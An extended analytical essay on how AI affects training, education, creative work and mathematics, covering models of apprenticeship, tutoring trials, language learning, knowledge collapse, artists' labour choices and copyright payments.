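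AI can also make training more valuable. Like the bookkeepers in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), experts may earn more once machines take over the simple tasks. Beginners then have more to gain from becoming experts, but they lose the simple work they would have done in exchange for their training.

Garicano and Luis Rayo model this conflict in *Training in the Age of AI*. The trainee has no money to pay for lessons and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the senior takes payment in cheap work and stretches out the training. AI raises what Rayo calls the floor, the level of knowledge at which a trainee becomes more useful than the software. It may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can do with AI's help. The result depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

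output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If this ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that level, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career path collapse.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained worker produces 1 unit a year, and a trainee hands over everything they produce until the training ends. A trainee who can already produce x could leave and keep x a year from now on. If they stay, they will earn 1 a year, but only after the remaining s years of training. With a discount rate of r, staying is worthwhile only if:

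x ≤ e^(−r × s)

The senior has to teach gradually, because a trainee who learns too much too early will leave. If the training lasts T years and the annual discount rate is r, the trainee's work is worth at most T × e^(−r × T) to the senior in today's money. This value is highest when T = 1 ÷ r, and the trainee then starts at 1 ÷ e, or 37 percent, of a trained worker's output. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the training lasts five years.

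Suppose AI can do everything that someone at 50 percent of a trained worker's output can do. Trainees are then useful only above that level, so the ratio is 2 and the senior can spread the remaining lessons over only about three and a half years. If AI reaches 80 percent, the ratio is 1.25 and the senior has little more than a year of training left to sell. The trained worker is still better than AI in both cases. But if AI at the 50 percent level also doubles what a trained worker can produce, the ratio rises to 4 and the full five years are worthwhile again.

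So the model does not predict that apprenticeships will disappear. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo described the situation as a race between the floor and the ceiling. Employers could see which is rising faster in their own trade by comparing what AI produces alone (the floor) with what an expert produces with AI's help (the ceiling). The model would predict the fall in hiring of beginners where the floor has risen faster, but a general hiring slump would look much the same.

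Somebody else could pay for the training. Rayo suggests that trainees might accept lower pay for some time after they qualify, or that governments might offer grants and loans. Garicano gives the example of Singapore, which refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs to firms that provide certain kinds of certified training. Both also want universities to raise students' skills above AI's before they start work, which would move more of the cost to students and taxpayers. It might also help a little that workers are changing jobs less often, because an employer who expects to keep a trainee can afford to lose money at first.

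### Learning a creative trade

Few illustrators or film editors have a formal apprenticeship, but junior jobs have served the same purpose. In animation, senior artists traditionally draw the main poses and juniors draw the frames in between, which helps the studio and teaches the juniors how movement works. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, describe an "Apprenticeship Gap" in which juniors judge in-between frames made by AI instead of drawing them. Woodbridge runs a studio of about 50 people in the north-west of England, so he has seen the change at first hand, but his account can't show how common it is. These juniors also still have jobs. The video editor who told Otis College that the budget no longer covered an assistant described a more serious loss, because there was no junior to learn the work.

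Figures on junior creative jobs are scarce. On Upwork, the most experienced freelancers lost more than beginners did, the opposite of the pattern in payroll data. The difference makes sense because a client who wants one finished picture benefits immediately when AI improves a beginner's work, while an employer must also consider the cost of teaching someone for several years.

Freelance beginners have no employer to train them. They learn on small, badly paid jobs such as simple logos, book covers for self-published authors and pictures for local businesses. These jobs are among the easiest for clients to give to AI. Without them, beginners have to support themselves through years of practice with savings, family money or other work. People with rich parents could still become illustrators, but others may have to give up before they are good enough to win the commissions that AI can't do.

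## Will people still teach and learn what a machine can do?

When degrees and first jobs pay less, people have less financial reason to study. They may still study for other reasons, and somebody may still pay for teachers. Demand for lessons directly affects the arts, because many musicians, painters and novelists earn part of their income from teaching.

### Teachers, tutors and sellers of answers

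So far AI seems to have changed what teachers do more than what they earn. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 occupations in Denmark that looked vulnerable to chatbots, including teaching, and found no significant change in earnings or hours, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds generative AI has not boosted worker earnings*. Chatbots saved their users 2.8 percent of working time on average, but new tasks, such as catching students who cheat, often took up the time saved. The Danish records end in 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

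In the United States, the average public school teacher earned about $72,000 in 2023–24, roughly 5 percent less than ten years earlier after inflation. That decline owes more to rising prices than to AI. Schools in England still struggle to find foreign language teachers, even though software has competed with them for years. *Language Trends England 2026*, a survey for the British Council (Collen, Finlayson and McKelvey, 2026), found that 51 percent of state secondary schools had trouble recruiting qualified language teachers, down from about two thirds in earlier years. More than 80 percent of the schools used AI in language teaching at least occasionally.

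Families also kept paying for private tuition at first. In South Korea they spent a record 29 trillion won (about $20 billion) on it in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, even though fewer children were in school than the year before.

Chegg, an American company that sold students worked answers to homework questions for a monthly fee, has done much worse. In May 2023 its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value in a day. Revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, and in October 2025 the company announced it would cut 45 percent of its remaining staff. It also blamed Google, which was sending fewer visitors to websites like Chegg's.

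Chegg sold information, which is only part of what a teacher provides. Teachers also look after children during the day, get them to do work they would rather avoid, and mark it in a way that employers and universities trust. A chatbot can explain fractions at any hour for almost nothing, but it can't look after a ten-year-old. Teachers' pay is therefore safer than Chegg's revenue, at least while AI tutors remain poor at making pupils work.

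### Can an AI tutor replace a human one?

Human tutoring is among the most effective things a school can buy. It raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which reports a two-year trial of a much cheaper alternative.

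The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who had fallen behind in maths already attended daily catch-up sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, these pupils spent the sessions practising on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. The other year groups carried on as usual, often with different practice software. The year groups using Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year, or about 0.14 for a pupil who took part all year.

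Earlier research had found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI, so the AI tutor may have added little. Almost all pupils tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on a suggested question. The programme was still good value at about $15 per pupil per year, though the schools were already paying for the sessions and the teachers who ran them.

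Younger children left alone with an AI tutor did even less. In two American trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the primary school pupils assigned to use an AI reading platform by themselves never opened it, despite having time set aside for it. Adults who sat with pupils to encourage them raised weekly use by only one to four minutes and did not improve the pupils' results.

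AI tutors look better when pupils don't have to start the conversation. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested one on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. When a pupil made a revealing mistake in maths, the platform opened a chat with a tutor. In some sessions an expert wrote the messages, and in others AI drafted them for an expert to check. The experts approved 76 percent of the drafts with almost no changes, and pupils learnt at least as much from these sessions as from human tutors alone. However, as Oreopoulos and Low point out, the platform presented every tutor as human, so the trial can't show whether pupils would try as hard with a tutor they knew was a machine.

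The largest gain in these trials came from lessons that teachers planned and led. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) followed 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone through eight weeks of maths. In half of the classes, pupils worked in pairs with Google's AI model for about half of their lessons, and the other classes had ordinary lessons. The AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The AI classes also had tablets or computers and a new lesson plan, so the AI may not explain the whole difference. Google, which sells the model, called the teachers' contribution essential.

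These results suggest that AI can take over much of the explaining, and perhaps let one tutor look after several pupils at once. That would lower the price of tuition and could reduce the number of tutors, unless many more families hired them. A music teacher whose pupils practise because they have a weekly lesson has less to fear than someone who answers maths questions online.

### Do people study less when it pays less?

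Economists have found several places where young people's job prospects changed for reasons unrelated to their schools. In India, Robert Jensen paid recruiters to visit 80 randomly chosen villages over three years and help young women find jobs in call centres and similar businesses. Few villagers had known about these jobs. School-age girls in those villages were about five percentage points more likely to be in school than girls in 80 other villages. Most were years away from applying for such a job, so the prospect of one seems to have been enough to raise enrolment.

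Good jobs for people with little schooling lead some students to leave school earlier. David Atkin studied Mexican towns where export factories opened between 1986 and 2000. For every 25 new jobs, about one pupil left school after ninth grade instead of continuing to twelfth. In the United States, the fracking boom raised the pay of men without much education. Elizabeth Cascio and Ayushi Narayan found that by 2011–15 it had also increased the share of teenage boys who dropped out of high school by about one percentage point in the average area with shale reserves.

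So schooling responds to pay, but most pupils did not change their plans in any of these cases. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because jobs in factories and oil fields drew teenagers out of school, while AI may lower the reward for studying without creating any such jobs. A teenager without a better option loses little by staying in school. American college enrolment rose for this reason after the 2008 financial crisis, and AI could have the same effect for a while.

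None of these studies can show whether adults would learn for pleasure. The people in them were young, their parents had a say, and many were studying mainly to get a job. A boy who leaves school to work in an oilfield might still read history for pleasure at forty.

Evidence on adults comes mostly from people who learn because they have to. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. Many used AI to plan their studies and try out new skills, but they increasingly chose skills that would win the next contract over skills that would help them develop in the long run. They also had trouble proving to clients that they had learnt anything. AI gave them lessons without the certificate or teacher's recommendation that a course would have provided, which is one reason people may keep paying for courses.

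### Foreign languages after machine translation

Foreign language learning is the best test so far, because software made the skill less necessary years before ChatGPT. Google Translate appeared as an app in 2010, and machine translation improved greatly once companies began using neural networks around 2015.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, the five languages they studied. In an essay for Convoco, Frey adds that the decline was smaller in IT and engineering, perhaps because conversations in those fields are more complicated.

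Students have turned away from languages too. American colleges had about 29 percent fewer enrolments in language courses in 2021 than in 2009, according to Worldcrunch. The Modern Language Association reported a fall of 9.2 percent between 2013 and 2016, and the decline then sped up, reaching 16.6 percent between 2016 and 2021. Total student numbers fell by only about half as much over nearly the same period, according to AAC&U, an association of American colleges.

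Machine translation probably contributed to the decline in enrolment, but we don't know how much. Enrolment peaked the year before the app came out. The financial crisis had just made students more anxious about jobs, and English and history also lost many students, although they had no equivalent of Google's translation software. Llanos-Paredes and Frey measured what employers wanted rather than what students chose.

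The decline was also uneven. More than a third of American language programmes grew or held steady between 2016 and 2021, according to Language Magazine. Enrolment in Korean had already risen by 13.7 percent between 2013 and 2016, even though Google translates Korean too and few American employers ask for it. Korean pop music and television are a more likely explanation for that rise than pay.

England shows how much depends on the rules that schools set. Collen and colleagues compare exam entries in 2025 with those in 2019:

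| Language | GCSE (age 16) | A-level (age 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +35% | −2% |
| French | +3% | −16% |
| German | −22% | −27% |
| Other modern languages | +36% | −19% |

The government has judged schools partly on how many pupils take a language at GCSE, so schools had a reason to encourage it. Pupils choose their A-levels more freely, often with a career in mind, and A-level entries fell in every group of languages. One teacher said students saw no financial or career benefit in a language A-level. In Ireland, where teenagers have the same translation apps as in England but universities require more subjects for entry, 70 percent of young people study a foreign language until 18.

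Teachers in England named the worldwide use of English as the greatest challenge, and that reason for English speakers not to learn other languages is older than AI translation. The decline also reinforces itself. When too few pupils want an A-level language class, 43 percent of schools cancel it, and 14 universities have stopped offering language degrees since 2014. Enthusiasm can keep individuals learning, but a teenager who loves German may have no class to join if too few others nearby want one.

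Duolingo, the most popular language-learning app, grew from about 15 million daily users in autumn 2022 to about 50 million three years later, while AI translation became excellent. Some users take its courses in maths, music or chess, and others need English for work, but many seem to be learning a language for fun. Most do not pay, and a few minutes a day rarely makes anyone fluent. Language learning has therefore survived much better than the income from teaching languages in universities, but it is doubtful that people's language skills have held up as well as either.

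### Computer science and the arts

Students seem to notice quickly when a career looks less promising. *Fall 2025 enrollment data* reports that American enrolment in computer science fell by 14 percent in graduate programmes and 3.6 percent among undergraduates in autumn 2025, after years of rapid growth. Students were not giving up on college in general, since total enrolment rose by 1 percent to 19.4 million, according to Briefly's *Fall Enrollment Increased 1%, International Students Declined*.

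AI is an obvious possible cause, because it writes code well and companies have hired fewer junior programmers. But many graduate students of computer science in the United States come from abroad, and stricter visa policies probably explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrollment. Undergraduate enrollment is a better guide to what Americans think of programming as a career, and it fell by only 3.6 percent.

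Arts students should care less about a fall in pay, because the arts were never a good way to get rich. In the early 2020s about 90,000 Americans a year completed a bachelor's degree in the visual or performing arts, even though art graduates were already among the lowest paid. Their choice shows that many people will accept a lower income to do what they like, but not that they would accept none, since most expected to earn something, if only by teaching or designing websites. Someone also has to pay the fees, and a student's willingness won't be enough if parents and banks stop believing that an art student will ever earn a living.

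### Studying without learning

People can also keep studying but learn less because AI does the hard part. Researchers check for this by letting some students use AI and then testing all the students without it.

The results depend on how students use AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them could use ChatGPT. In a test without AI straight afterwards, those students averaged 63.5 percent and the others 56.3 percent. A week later the lead had shrunk from 7.2 points to 3.9, which could be chance (p = 0.068). Some students with access to AI broke the rules in the first test, and the first gain looks somewhat smaller without them. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

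Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The 9 percent who just had it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but did no better than those students when writing unaided a week later. This result is unsurprising, though it comes from only about seven people.

This experiment favors AI more than ordinary homework would. Everyone had the same amount of time, most used nearly all of it, and they were paid for good results. At home, a student who gets an essay from ChatGPT in two minutes can spend the other 33 doing something else.

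A larger experiment in Turkish high schools came closer to that situation. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some pupils use GPT-4 freely while they practised maths. These pupils solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils who didn't have it, but scored 17 percent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm.

Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of how much a pupil learns when using an ordinary chatbot to meet a deadline. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI generally makes students learn less.

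Studies of adults at work show similarly mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which programmers who learnt an unfamiliar software library with AI did substantially worse in a later test than those who learnt without it. In another, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Experienced people may know enough to learn from a good draft that a beginner can only accept. If so, AI is least helpful for learning when people are new to the work.

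One much-quoted experiment deserves less weight than it gets. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues measured weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, many of whom couldn't quote from their essays afterwards. But *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute whether such measurements indicate any harm.

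Like translators who only correct machine drafts, other freelancers risk losing skills they already have. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that writers and programmers relied on paid work for practice, and could be left without their old craft or a new one when AI no longer needs correcting. Rajpal presents this as a prediction based partly on interviews, and nobody has yet measured how much skill these freelancers lose.

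### Do schools adopt AI where it helps least?

AI may also lead schools to teach the wrong subjects. It is most useful for teaching skills with clear rules and correct answers, which tend to be the skills it can replace at work. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models this idea.

A school divides a fixed number of hours between two skills. Skill A could be routine programming and skill B negotiation. AI makes an hour of A more productive in the classroom but lowers the pay for A in the labour market. Peterson compares two ways of choosing the hours:

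naive school: maximise (today's pay for A × skill in A) + (today's pay for B × skill in B)

informed school: maximise (future pay for A × skill in A) + (future pay for B × skill in B)

A naive school and an informed school start with the same timetable. As AI improves, the naive school sees pupils learning more programming per hour and adds programming hours, while the informed school sees that programming will pay less and cuts them. Peterson measures the mismatch as the difference between the two schools' programming hours, divided by total hours, and proves that it keeps growing as AI advances.

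Suppose pupils have ten hours a week, and their skill in each subject is the square root of the hours they spend on it, so each extra hour adds less. At first both subjects pay the same, and both schools give them five hours each. Then AI helps pupils learn 50 percent more programming in the same time but halves what programmers earn. The naive school now teaches 6.9 hours of programming and the informed school 3.6, a difference of a third of the teaching time, but pupils from the naive school earn only about 6 percent less than those from the informed school.

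The result assumes that the fall in pay outweighs the gain in teaching. If AI made programming lessons two and a half times as productive in this example, even the informed school would increase them to 6.1 hours, because a skill that pays half as much can still be worth teaching if pupils learn it very quickly.

The damage could go beyond lost pay. Peterson adds to the model skills that schools rarely measure, such as persistence, and assumes that pupils develop them by struggling with difficult work. If AI removes the struggle, a school that looks only at test scores won't notice the loss. In another version of the model, AI replaces people who have a middling level of a skill, while the basics and expertise keep their value. A naive school may then bring all its pupils up to the middling level, which no longer pays.

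Peterson's evidence for the central assumption is thin. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help to teach various skills, and a language model ranked how easily AI would replace those skills at work. Across 90 skills, the two sets of judgments had a moderate rank correlation of 0.38. Both are expectations rather than observed effects, and Peterson describes the evidence as only suggestive.

Students also have more say in what they study than they do in the model. The fall in computer science enrolment suggests that some of them consider the job market even if their teachers do not. The trap is more likely in compulsory schooling, where pupils can't choose what they are taught and a new curriculum takes years to agree.

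### Could shared knowledge collapse?

A programmer who solves a difficult problem often leaves an explanation that helps strangers, and a doctor who puzzles over an unusual case may improve how colleagues treat the next one. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) asks what happens if AI removes the reason to make this effort.

In their model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor has to know how diseases work in general and what is wrong with this particular patient. The same effort produces both, but the doctor gains mainly from knowing about the patient, while most of the benefit of the general knowledge goes to other people. When AI gives advice about the patient, doctors make less effort. Each is better off in the short run, but the profession learns less about how diseases work. Knowledge about a patient is worth more to a doctor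 who understands the disease, so the loss of general knowledge makes effort less rewarding too.

Kallel and El Louadi offer a simplified version that makes the process easier to follow:

next year's shared knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's shared knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ (delta) is the share of knowledge that goes out of date or gets forgotten each year, and λ (lambda) is how much each unit of effort adds for everyone else. Suppose shared knowledge is at 80 points, loses 5 percent a year and gains 4 points a year from people's efforts. The loss is also 4 points, so knowledge stays at 80. If AI cuts the yearly gain to 2 points, knowledge shrinks until it levels off at 40.

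That would be bad, but not a collapse. A collapse happens if people make less effort as shared knowledge shrinks. For example, if 5 percent of knowledge is lost each year and people's efforts add back only 2.5 percent of what remains, knowledge halves about every 27 years and never settles above zero.

In the full model, this happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves and if AI's advice is accurate enough. Otherwise, a society that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep it. More accurate AI can therefore help people up to a point and harm them beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that governments might want to limit AI's accuracy. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary ban on AI that gives such personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A government would probably struggle to justify giving patients worse diagnoses so that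 doctors keep thinking. Making it easier for people to share what they learn is a more practical policy. In the model, it always improves welfare and makes a collapse less likely.

Kallel and El Louadi stress that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the crucial number, how much less effort people make as AI improves. The best evidence that the process has begun is from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar websites and with places where people had little access to ChatGPT. But some of that thinking may have moved to private chats and company websites, where others can't see it, and people might spend the time they save on harder problems.

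The basic model also assumes that only people add to general knowledge, which is already doubtful when AI systems prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge itself. Knowledge can still collapse in that version, but some of it remains. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has only one generation at a time and gives everyone the same preferences. Real societies have older people who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the result.

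Differences in preferences matter most for people who learn without pay. People who study birds or medieval music for pleasure have little reason to stop because a machine knows more, and others will keep learning from whatever they share. Few people study tax law or drug interactions for pleasure, so effort in those fields will probably depend on rules, such as exams without AI or a requirement that doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the machine's.

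## Can creative work survive if the market stops paying for it?

People can study birds or medieval music for pleasure in their spare time, but a novel or a film takes months of work, and somebody has to cover the living costs of the people who make it. If buyers stop paying, whether such work survives depends on how much artists will give up to keep making it and on who else will pay.

### Artists who take jobs to buy time

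Economists usually assume that people would rather have free time and work only for the income. The economist David Throsby thought this described artists badly, and proposed an alternative in *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour* (1994). His artists want to spend time on art for its own sake and take other jobs only to cover their living costs. When the other job pays more per hour, they work fewer hours at it and spend the extra time on art. In a weaker version of the model, they also care about income beyond what they need, so they give up less income for art.

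The strong version comes down to simple arithmetic. If the other job pays more per hour than art does, then:

hours for art = (w × H − needs) ÷ (w − a)

Here H is the artist's working week in hours, w is hourly pay in the other job, a is hourly pay from art, and needs is the weekly income the artist must earn on top of any grant. Suppose a painter works 50 hours a week and needs €600.

| Situation | Hours for art | Hours in the other job |
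|---|---|---|
| Art pays €8 an hour, other job €20 | 33 | 17 |
| Art pays nothing, other job €20 | 20 | 30 |
| Art pays €8, other job €15 | 21 | 29 |
| Art pays nothing, other job €15 | 10 | 40 |
| The same, with a grant of €325 a week | 32 | 18 |

The painter's desire to paint is the same in every row, but losing all the income from painting reduces the time spent on it by 13 hours a week. A 25% pay cut in the other job reduces it by nearly as much, and the two together reduce it from 33 hours to 10.

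Australian artists depend on other work for much of their income. They earned an average of A$54,500 in 2021–22, according to a survey by Throsby and Katya Petetskaya reported in Nicholson's *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills* (2024). Only A$23,200 came from their own creative work, with A$15,300 from related work, such as teaching their art, and A$16,000 from jobs outside the arts. Throsby's *Preferred work patterns of creative artists* suggests that artists with more financial security are better able to work the creative hours they want.

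The model predicts that artists who lose income will make less art long before they stop wanting to make it. But the model assumes that artists want to make art, and AI might weaken that desire too.

### What happened when creative pay changed

File sharing let economists study what happens to creative work when pay falls. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other for free, and American revenue from recorded music roughly halved over the next decade. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, asked whether new music got worse. He built one index from critics' retrospective lists of the best music and two others from sales and airplay, adjusted for the music's age, on the principle that better music sells and gets played for longer. None of the three showed a decline in quality after 1999, and the two based on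 sales and airplay suggested an improvement.

Waldfogel points out that technology had also made it cheaper to bring music to market. A band could record at home and sell online, so it needed less revenue to cover its costs. AI lowers production costs too, which is a reason for some optimism about films and games.

But musicians in the 2000s could still earn money from concerts, and file sharing may even have helped them find an audience. The people who copied songs still wanted those musicians' work. A listener who plays a generated song doesn't need the musician, so AI threatens demand for musicians' work as well as payment for it.

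Italian opera offers evidence on what happens when creative work can earn more. After Napoleon's victories, Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright laws while other Italian states did not. Composers had typically earned a single fee from the theatre that ordered an opera. With copyright they could also charge for repeat performances, which gave them a reason to write operas that would last. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compared the states and found that those with copyright gained significantly more new operas. The operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and how long they stayed in use. Later extensions of copyright beyond the composer's lifetime brought no clear further gain.

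The timing of a military campaign had little to do with opera, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on creative pay. It shows that money can increase the amount and quality of creative work, even among people who presumably loved music already. This is compatible with Waldfogel's result, which comes from a period when recording became much cheaper, while an opera in 1805 still required a full-time composer, singers and an orchestra. Pay seems to matter most where work remains expensive to make.

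### Unpaid work online

Programmers answer questions on Stack Overflow without pay, so lost income can't explain why activity there fell after ChatGPT's release. Volunteers who enjoy helping have fewer people to help when people ask a chatbot instead.

Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found that activity in programmers' communities on Reddit, a general discussion site, did not fall comparably to activity on Stack Overflow. They suggest that Reddit users have stronger social ties. Stack Overflow strictly limits discussion and exists to provide correct answers, which a chatbot also provides, while people use Reddit partly to talk to each other.

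Wikipedia falls somewhere between the two. Neal Reeves and colleagues found little sign that ChatGPT had reduced editing in its first year or so. Liang Lyu and colleagues found that the articles most similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more readers and edits than others. In October 2025 the foundation that runs Wikipedia reported that human visits had fallen about 8 percent in a year, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

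Unpaid work done for other people depends on an audience as well as on free time. Someone who writes explanations for strangers needs strangers to read them, whereas a hobby gardener can grow tomatoes and eat them alone.

### Which kinds of work suffer most?

Losing working hours harms some art forms more than others. A poet with ten hours a week can still finish poems. A novel that takes 1,500 hours needs 45 weeks at 33 hours a week, but nearly three years at ten. Many writers would lose track of the book or give up.

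Unpaid creative work is harder to sustain when it requires collaboration. Five actors with ten free hours each a week can rehearse together only in the hours they share, which may be one evening. An orchestra needs dozens of people, a hall and someone to run it. Investigative reporting and long research projects also need money for expenses such as travel, lawyers or laboratory time.

AI will reduce some of these costs. One person may be able to make an animated film that once took a studio, but that removes the jobs in which other animators learned and earned a living. AI doesn't reduce the cost of a theatre company, where the point is to have several people in a room.

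### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a useful case because mathematicians resemble artists in their motives but live mostly on university salaries and public grants. Until this year, they were the only source of new proofs. In May an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about equal distances between points. By September AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. Mathematicians are still paid to produce results, even though AI now produces them too.

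On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on AI in their field. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems was always a proxy for understanding. Mathematicians used to spend years after a breakthrough on talks, simplifications and textbooks, and supervisors chose problems partly to develop their students' skills. A company that rushes to publish proofs gets the answers without this explanation or training. Within a week the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, 2026).

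Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied there that ideas of understanding have always changed. For example, the human proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that there is a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that many mathematicians, including him, care most about solving problems and see understanding as the means. Mathematicians who want to understand can learn from a machine's proof, but those who want to be the first to solve something have lost much of what made the work worth doing.

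#### Who gets the credit?

Mathematicians rarely sell their theorems, but they get credit for them, and universities and funders award jobs and grants based on that credit. A dispute over credit is therefore also a dispute over income. The concerns in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, include companies using published research without consent and the weakening of attribution, as The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* reports. The Fields medallists similarly raised questions of plagiarism when AI companies announce proofs without citing the earlier work they rely on.

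The problem is more personal for beginners. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. One described a research group that had chosen to work without much AI. A visitor heard about the group's unfinished problem and privately sent its leader an AI-generated proof. Another had published write-ups of proofs that AI had found, and called them good for a CV but nothing to be proud of.

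#### Are mathematicians losing heart or losing jobs?

In the same survey, 69.9 percent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) also reports that 77 percent felt less motivated to do research, 10 percent felt more motivated, and 76 percent expected a permanent post to become harder to get. The survey spread through mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's 700 solutions appeared.

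These people's motivation fell while they were still receiving their stipends, and Throsby's model does not allow for motivation to fall before income does. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), a doctoral student who loves mathematics explains why they decided to leave the profession after graduating. The student says that the profession is turning into something "I did not sign up for", and that neither job security nor AI's superior ability is the reason for leaving.

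There is little sign yet that AI has reduced the number of posts. Dartmouth College has paused 2027–28 admissions to its mathematics doctorate, which normally takes seven to nine students a year. But *It Is a Small Math Program* (D’Agostino, 2026) reports that the college gave a departmental review as the reason and is trying to cut $50 million from its spending. In *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (孙, 2026), a Dartmouth mathematician said that reduced federal support for theoretical research was a main cause, though AI also challenges the traditional training. The mathematician estimated that one doctorate costs $500,000 or more over five years. George Washington University paused its programme earlier for financial reasons and plans to offer funded places again in 2027.

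Doctoral admissions fell by 15 percent at 55 American research universities in autumn 2026, but that figure covers every subject. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) reports that applications from Americans rose by 3 percent while those from abroad fell by 21 percent. Visas and budgets explain that pattern better than AI does. Many students apply in December, so the first applications made since the autumn's AI breakthroughs are only now arriving.

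Salaries may hold up because universities don't mainly pay for theorems. In *Letter to a PhD student*, Bessis, a former research mathematician, argues that academia grew in the late twentieth century because more young people went to college. Universities hired professors to teach them, and research was partly a perk of the job and partly a way to rank candidates. If he is right, the number of posts depends more on student numbers than on who proves theorems. But a university could keep the teaching and pay for less research time. One survey respondent feared that administrators would compare $2,000 of AI use with a $40,000 grant for a researcher and choose the AI.

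Bessis advises students to finish their doctorates, keep trying new tools, and ask themselves whether they would do the same research if they did not have to earn a living. That question helps identify who would continue without pay, but it doesn't provide them with an income. A respondent to the survey suggested that supervisors give students small problems even when AI could solve them, though the students would still need funding while they did this work. The respondent's own first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student wanted done, and the work also brought a mentor.

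### Payment through copyright

One possible source of money is the companies that trained their models on human work. Copyright law can make them pay for licences in advance or damages afterwards.

The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. If the fees take a fifth and the publisher takes half of the rest, an author receives about $1,250 per book. This is a one-time payment that a novelist could live on for perhaps two weeks. Authors whose books weren't registered for American copyright in time got nothing.

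Licences pay similar amounts. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book, half of a $5,000 fee, to let a technology company train a model on it for three years. A company that trains on hundreds of thousands of books has little reason to pay much for any one of them, because leaving it out would hardly affect the model.

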